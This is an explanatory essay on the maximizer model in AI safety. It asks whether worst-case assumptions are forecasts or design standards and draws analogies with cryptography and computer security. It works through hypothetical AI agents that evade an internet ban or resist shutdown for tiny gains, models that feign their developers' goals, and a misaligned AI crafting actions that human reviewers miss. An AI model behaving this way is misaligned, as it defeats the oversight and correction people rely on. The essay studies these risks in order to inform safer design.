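# Maximizer Models in AI Safety: Worst-Case Design Standard or Prediction of Behavior

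## What the maximizer model says

Many arguments in AI safety start from an imagined agent, the maximizer, which always picks the action with the highest expected utility, however small the margin. A restriction is any rule, limit or device meant to stop an AI from doing something, such as an off-switch or a ban on internet access. A maximizer obeys a restriction only while obeying has the highest expected utility, so it will get around an off-switch if doing so has even slightly higher expected utility.

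Some people use the maximizer model to predict how advanced AI systems will behave, while others use it as a hard case that a safe design should withstand. Both groups rely on the same mathematics, which is much older than the worry about AI.

### Expected utility

The mathematics comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, each weighted by how probable the outcome is if the agent takes that action:

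EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here U(o) is the utility of outcome o, P_A(o) is the probability of o given action A, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. The rule is to choose the action with the highest total, or any of the tied actions if several share it. Utility in this sense need not be money or pleasure, and it need not be selfish. An agent that wants only clean rivers can have a utility function.

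The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it keeps the walker dry but encumbered in any weather, which has a utility of 5. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if the day stays clear and 0 if it rains, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the three utilities were instead 4, 8 and 2, the outcomes would be ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for carrying it, so the walker should leave it at home. The choice therefore depends on the distances between utilities as well as their order.

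But multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change any of the agent's choices. A lead of 0.4 is therefore not small in any sense that affects the choice. Multiplying every utility by a thousand would make the lead 400, and the agent would still choose the same option.

### Why no gain is too small

Suppose a company asks an agent to write a market report and forbids it to go online. A report written under the ban is worth 100 on the agent's utility function. A quick look at the web would make the report slightly better, worth 101. If the attempt fails, because a monitor cuts the agent off halfway through, the result is worth 95. Write p for the chance that the attempt succeeds:

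EU(obey) = 100

EU(attempt) = 101p + 95(1 − p) = 95 + 6p

At a 90% chance of success, the attempt has an expected value of 100.4 points, 0.4 more than obeying, so the agent goes online. It accepts a 10% risk of losing 5 points for a 90% chance of gaining 1. The two options have equal expected value when 95 + 6p = 100, where p is the chance of success, so the agent obeys if p is below 5/6, or about 83%.

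The agent obeys the ban only because obeying has higher expected utility, and the ban affects that calculation only through the loss from a failed attempt. A tester who saw the agent stay offline at an 80% chance of success could infer that the odds were too low for it to try, but not that it respects rules. If a more skilful agent or a less attentive monitor raised the chance to 90%, the behavior would change even though the utility function stayed the same.

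A stiffer penalty for failure helps up to a point. If obeying is worth O, success S and failure F, the break-even chance of success is (O − F)/(S − F). Lowering the value of failure from 95 to 0 raises the break-even chance from 83% to about 99%, and lowering it to −900 raises the chance to about 99.9%. But as long as success is worth more than obeying, no finite penalty raises it to 100%, so an agent that is sure enough of succeeding will still make the attempt.

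The trouble with maximizers arises even when a goal can be completed, not only when it is open-ended, like making more money or more paperclips. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) uses the example of the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*, whose only task is to fill one cauldron. If the broom is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will keep looking for ways to raise that probability, in case the cauldron has a leak, for example. LessWrong's *Mild optimization* gives a simpler example of an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, but the AI still ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car above one with a 0.999 chance, so it has a reason to keep working even after it has painted a car pink.

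Other choice rules have a stopping point. Under what economists call satisficing, an agent accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold, such as 0.95. The agent can stop searching once it finds one, but it could still choose an extreme plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success, because that plan also meets the threshold. Another proposal, the quantilizer, picks at random from roughly the top 1% of options instead of searching for the best one. Neither agent is a maximizer, and the argument about tiny gains does not apply to them unchanged.

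*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes an agent with three options: leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. In the simplest version, these options differ only in how likely the button is to be pressed. Suppose the probability is g if the agent leaves the button alone and f, which is lower, if it tries to prevent the press. If the agent assigns value u to staying on and v to shutting down, trying to prevent the press raises its expected value by (g − f) × (u − v). That product is positive whenever u exceeds v, however slightly, so a maximizer tries to prevent the press. If v is larger, it tries to get the button pressed. Thornley proves the result for a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximizers, and also proves that sufficiently patient agents will accept a loss now to control the button later.

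### What the derivation takes for granted

This arithmetic is not in dispute, but it describes a real machine only to the extent that the machine meets its assumptions, which are hard to meet.

In the maximizer model, the agent must have one fixed utility function that ranks every pair of outcomes, including pairs the agent has never encountered. Agents could fail to meet this requirement. Thornley discusses "preferential gaps", in which an agent prefers neither of two options and still has no preference after a small improvement to one of them, whereas an indifferent agent would then prefer the improved option. An agent with a gap between obeying and not obeying might not act on a slight advantage, because it has no common scale on which to compare the two options.

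The agent must also search over all the actions open to it. If it never considers going online, that action's score of 100.4 makes no difference. Soares concedes that no real program could evaluate every action in a realistic setting, and calls the workable version "sorta-argmax", which searches for a high-scoring action within the time available. How far this weakens the argument depends on how wide the search is. A wide search causes the problem that Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes, using an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. When the programmers penalize giving people heroin, the AI gives them cocaine instead. When they penalize all the known drugs, it looks for a new one. The problem arises in rich domains, where nobody can list all the near neighbors of a forbidden act, but not in a domain as simple as tic-tac-toe.

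The agent's choice also depends on its estimate of its chance of success. In the example the true chance is 90%, but if the agent wrongly believes it is 80%, it obeys. An agent with a true chance of 70% that believes it has 90% will disobey, even though disobeying is worth 99.2 to it and obeying is worth 100. Bad estimates therefore make an agent less predictable, but not necessarily safer.

The last condition, and the easiest to miss, is that an agent never chooses an action when it prefers another available one. Thornley explicitly states this as an assumption. People violate it every day, and whether AI systems do is an empirical question. The derivation shows what follows if a system meets these conditions, but not that any real system meets them.

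### How developers make present AI systems

Soares's broom runs a program that somebody wrote, with an explicit scoring function and an explicit search for high scores. One could check the maximizer model's assumptions against such a program by reading its code, but developers don't build today's general-purpose AI systems that way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that these systems learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions. Each has a neural network at its core, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called "weights". When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance.

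In pre-training, a language model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and other material. Developers then refine the model in post-training. They may train it further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others. Sometimes the reward reflects what human raters prefer. For mathematics and computer code, it can come from checking whether the answer is right. Developers then often connect the model to tools such as a web browser and a memory, and to software that lets it plan and act over many steps. The result is an AI agent that works toward goals its users set in ordinary language.

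No one writes down a utility function for the finished system at any stage. The training algorithm uses a numerical reward to adjust the network's weights, but the trained network need not choose its actions by calculating how much reward they will bring. It might pursue something that was correlated with reward during training, or it might have no single goal that covers every situation. Thornley describes deep learning as "an enormous, automated process of trial-and-error", and adds that the engineers in charge have little idea what goes on inside the systems it produces.

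Reinforcement learning favors whatever scores higher, which gives some reason to expect a model to become more like a maximizer as training goes on. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a different account of AI assistants, in which a language model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, we should predict whether an assistant will respect an off-switch by asking what such a character would do, and a utility calculation may be a poor guide to that.

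Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, directly tested one step in the argument, whether models produce better work for outcomes they prefer. They asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in one country or another, and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. The functions correctly predicted about 94% of the choices held back from the fitting. By this measure the models look like agents with coherent utilities. Zhou and Ackerman then had the same models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that if their entry won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which ranked either high or low on the model's own utility function. A panel of other AI models judged the entries blind. Entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons,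 which is indistinguishable from chance.

That figure alone is weak evidence against the maximizer model. A strict maximizer would do its best for a small prize as well as a large one, so the entries would be equally good. A second comparison is stronger evidence. Both versions of the prompt offered the same prize, funding for a children's hospital, but one also urged the model to do well, and the urged entries won about 77% of the time. So the models could do better work than they did for the prize alone, even though nearly anyone would call that prize good. The models could still be maximizers if they prefer to avoid effort, or if they value following the wording of a request. But either assumption changes the utility function measured in the first part of the experiment. Essay quality is also very different from tampering with an off-switch. Still, the experiment shows that a utility function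 can predict a system's stated choices very well and be of little use in predicting what the system does next.

The maximizer model could be a prediction about the AI systems that companies are building, or a case that their designs should be able to withstand. A theory of choice can describe behavior poorly and still be useful for another purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expected utility theory makes faulty predictions about people in many real situations, and that this does not settle whether people ought to follow it. Similarly, an engineer might assume that an AI is a maximizer without believing that training produces one, so that a safeguard (a restriction or design feature that people rely on to prevent harm) does not depend on the AI passing up small gains. The claim that an AI will defeat a restriction whenever it would gain from doing so fits either use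 on its own, and evidence that would refute it as a prediction might not undermine it as a rule for designers.

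## A forecast and a design standard told apart

Two engineers could both say "An advanced AI will disable its off-switch if it gains anything by doing so" and mean different things. One may be forecasting how AI systems will behave, and evidence can make that forecast more or less probable. The other may be stating a design standard, a rule that nobody should rely on the off-switch unless people would stay safe even if the AI were a maximizer. The case for that rule depends on how much harm it prevents and how much of a burden it is to follow.

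A building code that requires an office floor to hold a packed crowd is a design standard in this sense. A low headcount on an ordinary Monday would not show that the code is wrong, though it would disprove a prediction that the office would be packed that day.

### What would count against each

A forecast about maximizers has to specify which systems it covers, in what circumstances, and how often they will break a restriction. The hardest part to specify is how much a system would gain by breaking it. If an AI leaves its off-switch alone, a defender of the forecast can reply that the AI must have preferred to shut down, or thought it would probably fail to disable the switch. If that reply is always available, no behavior could count against the forecast.

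A fair test therefore fixes in advance how much the system would gain by breaking a rule. A tester could choose a task that the system reliably tries to do well, add a rule that lowers its score by a few points if followed, and leave an obvious way around the rule that always works. If the system follows the rule anyway, that is evidence against the forecast. Breaking the rule for one point supports the forecast more than breaking it for fifty, because many agents that are not maximizers would also break it for fifty. Arguments about training also count as evidence if they give a reason to expect training to produce maximizers.

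None of this directly refutes a design standard. A critic of a standard has to show that no design can meet it, that meeting it does not prevent the harm, or that meeting it is too burdensome. As a commenter on Arbital's *AI safety mindset* points out, advice to think like a security engineer often rests on an unstated assumption about how the burden of extra work compares with the harm from attacks.

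A design standard that assumes the AI is a maximizer can be justified at a much lower probability than a forecast that it is one, but the probability still matters. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion if the AI is a maximizer, but is useless otherwise. It is worth buying if the chance that the AI is a maximizer is above 0.1%. Evidence that lowers the chance from 60% to 5% overturns the forecast that the AI is probably a maximizer, but the safeguard still saves $50 million on average. If further evidence lowers the chance to 0.01%, the average saving is only $100,000, which is less than the safeguard costs.

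The two engineers should also respond differently to someone who says the scenario is far-fetched. The forecaster has to deny it and give evidence, while the engineer with a design standard can agree and argue that the precaution is a small burden compared with the harm it is meant to prevent. But someone who predicts that AIs will disable their off-switches, then says when challenged that this was only a precaution, has abandoned the prediction.

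Published work contains clear cases of both. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends monitoring and access control because they can reduce harm "even if the model is misaligned", meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. A reader can accept that advice without a view on how likely misalignment is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, makes a forecast in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He does not ask for strict guarantees and would accept any method with a significant chance of leaving survivors. He thinks even this is too difficult, though he does not call safe AI impossible in principle. This is a claim about the world that could be wrong, so nobody can defend it as mere caution.

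### Six reasons to assume the worst

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris lists six reasons for assuming that something will go as badly as possible, which he thinks people often confuse. Mary Phuong, commenting on the essay, proposed sorting them by asking when people should believe that things will go badly, because they really will, and when people should focus their efforts on worlds where things go badly. The first question calls for a forecast and the second for a decision. People can make that decision, for example by adopting a design standard, even if they expect things to go well.

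The reason closest to the maximizer model is that something may be optimizing against the designers. Suppose ten smart people check a misaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden dangers. Shlegeris expects the AI to come up with something harmful that they miss. Even if only a small share of possible actions would be disastrous, the AI does not choose at random. Shlegeris would agree that the disastrous action is a weird one, but would add that a powerful search is selecting for actions like it. A critic would then have to argue that there is no such search, that no disastrous action exists, or that the AI could not find one. This is a conditional forecast of what happens once a capable, misaligned AI exists, and it does not cover how likely anyone is to build one.

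Things can also go badly without an adversary, if most of the possible outcomes are bad. Shlegeris takes his example from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues argue that training has more paths to a system that only pretends to share its developers' aims than to one that robustly shares them. If so, developers will probably get a bad system even though nothing is steering toward one. This too is a forecast, so someone who holds it should argue about the actual proportion of bad outcomes rather than concede that the danger is far-fetched.

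The clearest reason to use a worst-case assumption as a design standard is to find a general solution. A researcher may assume the worst so that the solution does not depend on good luck, much as a cryptographer assumes an eavesdropper who reads every message. Shlegeris describes researchers developing a training method on the assumption that they will have no tools for interpreting what happens inside a network. They do not believe this, but they want an alternative to relying on such tools. They can admit that the assumption is too pessimistic and keep working with it until someone convinces them it makes the problem impossible.

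Shlegeris's next reason is that extra work has the most marginal impact where success and failure are about equally likely, so an optimist should prepare for worlds that are worse than expected. This is a reason for choosing what to work on, but it can easily turn into a belief about what will happen. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), alignment researcher Paul Christiano warns against a hopeful version of this mistake. People who think the situation is nearly hopeless should not assume a particular lucky break and plan as if it had happened, because even if the problem turns out to be easy, they will probably have guessed wrong about what makes it easy. A researcher who works on maximizers because the work seems valuable could make the pessimistic version of the mistake and come to think that maximizers are likely.

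A problem can be a high priority even if it will probably never materialize. Ben Garfinkel, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that people who study threats to humanity's survival tend to be more concerned about the ones that are harder to analyze. He thinks a person first hearing of such a threat might reasonably put the chance of disaster at around 10%. Someone who gives that estimate is forecasting that the disaster probably won't happen, but a 10% chance is high enough to justify a lot of work.

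Shlegeris also thinks it is worth eliminating many small risks, even though each is unlikely. For example, a terrorist might join the team that labels an AI's training data and poison the data. Shlegeris does not find this very likely, but guesses that there are 100 other scenarios about as plausible. If each of 100 independent scenarios had a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This reason is partly a forecast that something on the list may well go wrong, and partly a design standard, because a designer can guard against any one item while agreeing that it probably won't happen.

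The last reason, which Shlegeris credits to Ryan Greenblatt, is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their plans to go better than they do. This is a forecast based on track records, so it justifies making an estimate more pessimistic by roughly as much as similar estimates have been too optimistic, but not assuming the worst case.

### Why the training process is not an adversary

Shlegeris wrote the essay after noticing that he had been confusing two of these reasons, being optimized against and facing a space of mostly bad outcomes. The confusion matters most when thinking about training. A misaligned AI may look for gaps in the developers' checks, but stochastic gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights in training, isn't optimizing to get past them.

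Suppose an AI has 10,000 possible plans, and 10 of them would do harm and get past human reviewers. A process that picked plans at random would choose one of the 10 with probability 0.1%. If the reviewers learned to catch nine of them, the risk would fall to 0.01%. But an AI that is looking for a harmful plan the reviewers will miss will use the remaining one, so catching the other nine achieves almost nothing unless the last one is too hard to find.

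Now suppose that training could produce any of 10,000 models with equal probability, and that 10 of these are dangerous but would pass every test. The developers have a 0.1% chance of getting a dangerous model. If they improve their methods so that only one of the 10 remains possible, the risk falls to about a tenth. In Shlegeris's own example, if half of the policies that gradient descent might find were aligned, humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving. The risk from training depends on how common the dangerous models are. Showing that one exists tells developers little about that risk, because a model they never produce can't interfere with anything.

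The assumption of equal probability makes this example simpler than real training. Gradient descent favors models that score well, so the risk depends on how common dangerous models are among those that training is likely to reach. If the scoring method accidentally rewards cheating, training could usually produce models that cheat, even if such models are very rare among all possible networks. Developers can add to the problem by retraining a model until it passes a safety test, since this favors models that pass for any reason, good or bad. The lack of an adversary therefore does not show that training is safe, but anyone who thinks a bad result is likely needs an argument about how often it happens.

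In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Quintin Pope criticizes Yudkowsky's recommendation of a security mindset, the habit of asking how to make a system fail and fixing flaws before anyone shows how to exploit them. Pope answers that most fields are not like computer security. People do not raise children with a security mindset, for example, and he considers child-rearing an important analogue of training an AI. He argues that machine learning systems face less adversarial pressure during training than computer systems do, although they might have hostile users later. This is a good objection to forecasting disaster merely because training could go wrong. It is much weaker against a rule for deploying a finished system, because the system might itself look for gaps in its safeguards.

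### How much a cautious designer should assume

A similar disagreement appears in the comments on *AI safety mindset*, where Yudkowsky compares AI safety with computer security. One commenter observed that he often calls for a security mindset before any intelligent adversary exists, to argue that a design might create one. The commenter distinguished two precautions. The weaker is to "conservatively assume that your maximizers might maximize really well", which the commenter found "intuitive and pretty defensible". The stronger is to assume that any use of gradient descent to do something really impressive "may produce a malicious superintelligence". The commenter called this "considerably more speculative" and thought the page lacked a defense of it.

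A designer who makes only the weaker assumption already has a maximizer and doesn't rely on it being bad at maximizing. The stronger assumption is about what a training run will produce. Both can be design standards, since a cautious designer could adopt either without thinking it likely to be true. But the weaker one creates extra work only for people who are building maximizers, while the stronger one applies to nearly every ambitious project in machine learning. The stronger one therefore takes more work to follow, and its defenders need a better argument that the danger is probable enough to justify that work.

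A short reply in the thread instead forecasts that hill-climbing, or repeatedly keeping changes that improve a score, will produce a superintelligence that does not share the original goal if it has enough computing power and a rich enough space of programs to search. The evidence is human evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly care about other things. This single case shows that such a mismatch can happen, but it is a poor guide to how often training will produce a malicious system.

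Another comment on the page distinguishes two ways training can go wrong. Developers might optimize a system for a goal X and dislike the result when it achieves X, or they might optimize for X and get a system that pursues a different goal, Y. The commenter agreed that getting Y is a real problem, but said Yudkowsky had only asserted that dealing with it resembles defending against an intelligent adversary.

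Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed only that safe AI is hard for some of the same reasons as cryptography. If an AI pursues the intended goal X, its designers have to foresee the unexpected ways of achieving X, which pits their search against the AI's. He thinks that most of the obvious training methods will by default produce a system that pursues some Y instead, and a sufficiently advanced one may pretend to pursue X. Like programmers who have fixed every security hole they know of, designers who have removed every difference they know of between X and Y cannot be sure that none are left, so they should write down their reasoning and let other people look for mistakes in it.

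This is a good argument for treating a finished and capable system as a possible adversary. But Yudkowsky's claim about what happens by default is a forecast, and it needs separate evidence. In one of his examples, a system learning to play Go at first optimizes something merely related to winning, but with more work its developers get the target close enough that it does win. Yudkowsky thinks this is possible because the Go board is a tightly defined world, and he expects more trouble in the real one. How much more is an empirical question that we can't answer with a rule about being careful.

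### Three sentences that mix the readings

"A maximizer would almost certainly disable its off-switch, so advanced AI will almost certainly disable its off-switch." The speaker has confused the probability that a maximizer would do this with the probability that an advanced AI will. Let M mean that the AI is a maximizer and D that it disables the switch:

P(D) = P(D | M) × P(M) + P(D | not M) × P(not M)

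Suppose a maximizer would disable the switch with probability 95%, and any other AI with probability 2%. If the probability that the AI is a maximizer, P(M), is 10%, the total probability that it disables the switch is 0.095 + 0.018, or about 11%. If P(M) is 60%, the total is about 58%. The result depends heavily on P(M), which a probability of catastrophe calculated from the maximizer model alone leaves out. Someone who uses the model only as a design standard doesn't need to estimate P(M).

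Evidence about how a model will behave does not by itself show that we can skip designing for a maximizer. Suppose a model left its off-switch alone in all 10,000 trials. If it stood to gain by disabling the switch and knew it could, the trials are strong evidence that it does not do so at every opportunity. If the trials were also independent and representative of real use, a standard statistical bound puts the true rate below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At that upper limit, the model would still make about 300 attempts to disable the switch in a million uses. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm one attempt could do and how much a better design would cost. For a program that sorts email, the trials might be enough reassurance.

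Even if no known design is safe against a maximizer, it does not follow that advanced AI will probably cause a catastrophe. That conclusion is a forecast, and a failure to meet the design standard is not enough to support it. Similarly, an expert can pick most front-door locks, but that does not mean most houses will be burgled. Someone could repair the argument by adding that developers will probably build a maximizer, that they will rely on one of the unsafe designs, and that the AI will be able to do catastrophic harm once it defeats that design. Each of these additions is also a forecast and needs evidence.

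## How computer security assumes a capable adversary

A cryptographer designing a cipher assumes, as a design standard, that an enemy will intercept every encrypted message, but doesn't have to believe it. Most people's messages interest nobody else, and a spy who intercepts one may not try to decrypt it. Cryptographers have used standards like this for well over a century, so there is a long record of when they help.

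### What cryptographers concede to the enemy

In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published a study of military ciphers that set out six requirements for a good one. The best known is that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern version, in which the security of a cipher must depend only on the choice of its key, and designers should treat everything else, including the method of encryption, as public knowledge. The key is a secret setting that the sender and receiver share, such as a scrambled alphabet for replacing letters.

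Sooner or later an army will lose a cipher machine, or a clerk will sell the manual. The army then has to design and distribute a new machine if it relies on keeping the machine secret, but it can issue a new key by the next morning if it relies only on the key. Petitcolas draws the general lesson that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace.

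Not everyone agreed at the time. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, quote Kerckhoffs's remark that everyone accepted his last three requirements, which were about convenience in the field, but not the first three, which include this one. Some people still had doubts in 1975, when the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended that computer systems have open designs. In a footnote, which Levchenko (2017) reprints for a university course in *Principles*, they explain that people used to military security would rather keep the design secret anyway, because this makes an attack harder and more likely to be noticed. But even these critics generally accepted that a system shouldn't depend on the attacker's ignorance.

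In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon assumed that the enemy can intercept and record the signal and knows what system the sender is using. He gave two answers to the objection that real codebreakers often don't know the system. First, this uncertainty can be counted as part of the key. If the sender might be using any of three ciphers with a million keys each, the enemy has to consider three million possibilities instead of one million, which is not much of an obstacle. Second, the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because people should expect the enemy to discover their system eventually. So the standard rests partly on a modest forecast that secrets get out over the years.

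Shannon assumed the enemy lacked the key, since no cipher could otherwise keep the message secret. He first asked what would stop an enemy with unlimited time and manpower. Perfect secrecy, where the enemy learns nothing new about the message from the intercepted text, is possible, but it requires at least as many keys as possible messages. For a continuing stream of messages, the sender must supply new key material at least as fast as the messages produce information.

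More convenient ciphers usually fail against such an enemy. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but about 30 letters of intercepted English usually leave only one plausible reading. Shannon therefore also studied how much work the enemy must do to find that reading. Modern cryptographers usually assume a limit on the enemy's computing power, but they don't guess which method of attack the enemy will choose.

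### A design that defeats every attack

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), call the goal of preventing all unauthorized use "a negative kind of requirement". It is hard to prove that a system meets it, because the designer has to show that no possible threat has been overlooked. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares this with ordinary engineering in terms borrowed from mathematical logic. An ordinary engineer needs one design that works:

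∃d: design d works

A security engineer needs a design against which every feasible attack fails:

∃d ∀a: attack a fails against design d

The symbol ∃d means "there is a design d", and ∀a means "for every attack a that the opponent could find". An engineer can show that a bridge design works by building a bridge that stands. But a thousand failed attacks on a cipher are only evidence that the next one will fail, and a single successful attack shows that the cipher is insecure. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that testers had tried to break into many general-purpose computer systems and had succeeded every time.

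Security expert Bruce Schneier describes the habit of thought needed to plan for a capable adversary in *The Security Mindset* (2008). He once opened a children's ant farm and found a card to send to the company so that it would mail the ants. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he told it to. He thinks this mindset is unnatural for most people, including engineers, who concentrate on making things work rather than on how to make them fail.

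Several readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. They have a point, since a bridge has to survive every wind up to some strength, which is also a "for every" requirement. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as floods and lightning, while security professionals study failures that somebody causes on purpose, and added that accidental failures are often far more likely.

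Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a calculation in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, and 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs make it misbehave. A tester trying a billion random inputs a second would need about 10²²⁹¹ seconds to find one of them, so the program would almost certainly never fail by accident. But an attacker who understands the program might be able to construct a bad input directly.

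Coral, the security expert in the dialogue, says that the optimization matters more than the adversary, because the danger comes from anything that systematically selects for the rare bad cases. So the comparison with AI does not depend on malice, because a maximizer with no ill will also searches for rare options that score well.

### The password check that leaked

A program that checks passwords can reveal them through the time it takes to respond. Saltzer (1975), in *Case Studies of Protection System Failures*, an informal working paper for a course at MIT, describes a real case on a shared computer. Anyone who supplied another user's password gained that user's privileges. The program compared the supplied password with the stored one character by character and stopped with an error at the first mismatch. The error message did not reveal which character was wrong.

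An attacker found a way to work out the password. The computer kept recently used blocks of memory, called pages, in fast storage and moved the others to slower storage. The attacker placed a guess so that its first character was at the end of one page and the rest was on the next, then waited until the computer had moved both pages to slow storage. If the first character was wrong, the program stopped there. Otherwise, it went on to the second character, so the computer had to fetch the second page.

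The attacker then timed a read from that page. If it took microseconds, the page was already in fast storage, so the first character was right, while a read of milliseconds meant it was wrong. Once the attacker had the first character, they moved the guess along by one place and started on the second.

Someone guessing a password of eight lowercase letters might have to try all 26⁸ possibilities, or about 209 billion. An attacker who can check one letter at a time needs at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses.

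Arbital tells a similar story about an imaginary builder who keeps a password-protected machine in a fortress and has a mathematical proof that the program only replies "Yep" or "Nope". The proof is sound, but it covers the content of the replies, not their timing. When a cryptographer suggests timing them, the builder can't believe this would work over the internet, where delays vary so much. The cryptographer proposes trying a million passwords and looking for statistical differences in the response times.

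Experts had similar doubts about timing attacks on web servers. Brumley and Boneh note in *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (2003) that people generally thought the many processes running at once on a server would mask any timing differences. They tested this on OpenSSL, which many websites used to encrypt their connections. A server's private key depended on two secret primes. The time the server took to decrypt a number chosen by the attacker depended on whether that number was just above or just below one of the primes, so Brumley and Boneh could work out the prime one binary digit at a time. From a machine in another building on their campus network, they extracted a 1024-bit private key in about two hours, using about a million queries. OpenSSL already included an optional defense, but common applications hadn't turned it on.

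These cases show that competent people can dismiss an attack that works, but not how often they do, since exotic attacks that fail seldom become famous. A stronger reason to fix the password check is that the fix requires negligible extra computing. If the program always compares every character before it answers, it closes this leak, and nobody has to estimate how likely an attacker is to think of timing the replies.

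### Ordinary paranoia and the security mindset

Yudkowsky's dialogue divides the security mindset into two skills. The easier one, which the character Coral calls "ordinary paranoia", is to imagine attacks and block each of them. A programmer with this skill realizes that someone might try to read the file of passwords, and so hides or encrypts it. The harder skill is to defend against mistakes in one's own assumptions. A programmer with that skill doesn't want to rely on nobody being able to read the file, and so has the computer store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they type and compares the result with the stored hash.

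One of Saltzer's cases shows why this is better than blocking attacks one at a time. On an early shared computer at MIT, an administrator was editing the file of user names and passwords while an operator used the same editor to update the "message of the day", which everyone saw at login. The editor used the same temporary file for both, so the whole password list ended up in the message. There was no attacker, and a list of possible attacks would probably not have included this accident. It would have done much less harm if the file had contained hashes instead of passwords.

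Adding more protections of the same kind does not help much. Suppose a programmer encrypts the password file, then encrypts the key, and continues until there are seven keys in seven places. If an attacker had a 10% chance of finding each key, independently of the others, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million. But Coral points out that an attacker who has found two of the keys has probably discovered a way to read the disk directly, and can read the others the same way. If a single bug exposes the whole disk, the chance of finding all seven keys is about the chance of finding that bug.

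Coral often thinks that how likely a strange attack is is the wrong question to ask. Some companies used to send email from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't control, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Someone registered the domain and received the replies, including some with bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. An ordinary paranoid would have asked how likely it was that anyone would register the domain, while someone with the full security mindset would have noticed that the companies were relying on a belief they hadn't checked and looked for a design that didn't need it. On this view, an unlikely failure matters because it shows that the designer has misunderstood the system, and the same misunderstanding may cause other, more likely failures.

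But a design with fewer assumptions still has some. Saltzer describes a system that stored its passwords in a supposedly irreversible form. A team of testers worked out how to reverse the scrambling. Their method failed at first because an error in a mathematical subroutine made the system scramble passwords incorrectly, but the incorrect scrambling was also reversible, and they broke in. Coral would therefore hide the file of hashes as well, as a second line of defense. The dialogue then applies the same approach to AI, where Yudkowsky wants designs that are safe however fast an AI improves.

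### Schneier's objections to worst-case thinking

Two years after he praised the security mindset, Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, criticized people who imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain to happen. He was writing for CNN, mainly about terrorism, and made four objections:

1. Worst-case thinking considers only half of the costs and benefits. It concentrates on extreme but improbable risks and does a poor job of assessing outcomes.
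2. It begs the question, by assuming that anyone who proposes an action has to prove that the nightmare scenario is impossible.
3. It can support any position or its opposite. A nuclear power plant could melt down, but if nobody builds it, a shortage of power could lead to anarchy.
4. It rewards ignorance, because it focuses on what people don't know and can imagine instead of on what they do know.

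This is consistent with Schneier's earlier essay, which had already distinguished noticing a flaw from deciding what to do about it. A student had collected her car from a dealership just by giving her last name, and wrote about how a thief could exploit this. Schneier thought the important thing was that she had noticed the flaw. Whether the dealership should tighten its security was a separate question that depended on factors such as its liability and insurance.

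Security engineers can separate these questions by using a threat model, which states what they assume an adversary knows, wants and can do. Within the threat model they assume the worst, so a cipher has to withstand whatever attack the adversary finds. But they choose the threat model itself by considering how likely attacks are and how burdensome the defenses would be. Anyone willing to supply enough key can have perfect secrecy, but most people accept weaker protection. In *Password Security*, Morris and Thompson describe the Unix password scheme, which they developed in response to attacks they had observed, as "a compromise between extreme security and ease of use". Arbital praises NASA for refusing to launch a space probe whose software would crash if the planets lined up, but it also accepts that fixing every exotic bug might be a poor use of resources for a word processor.

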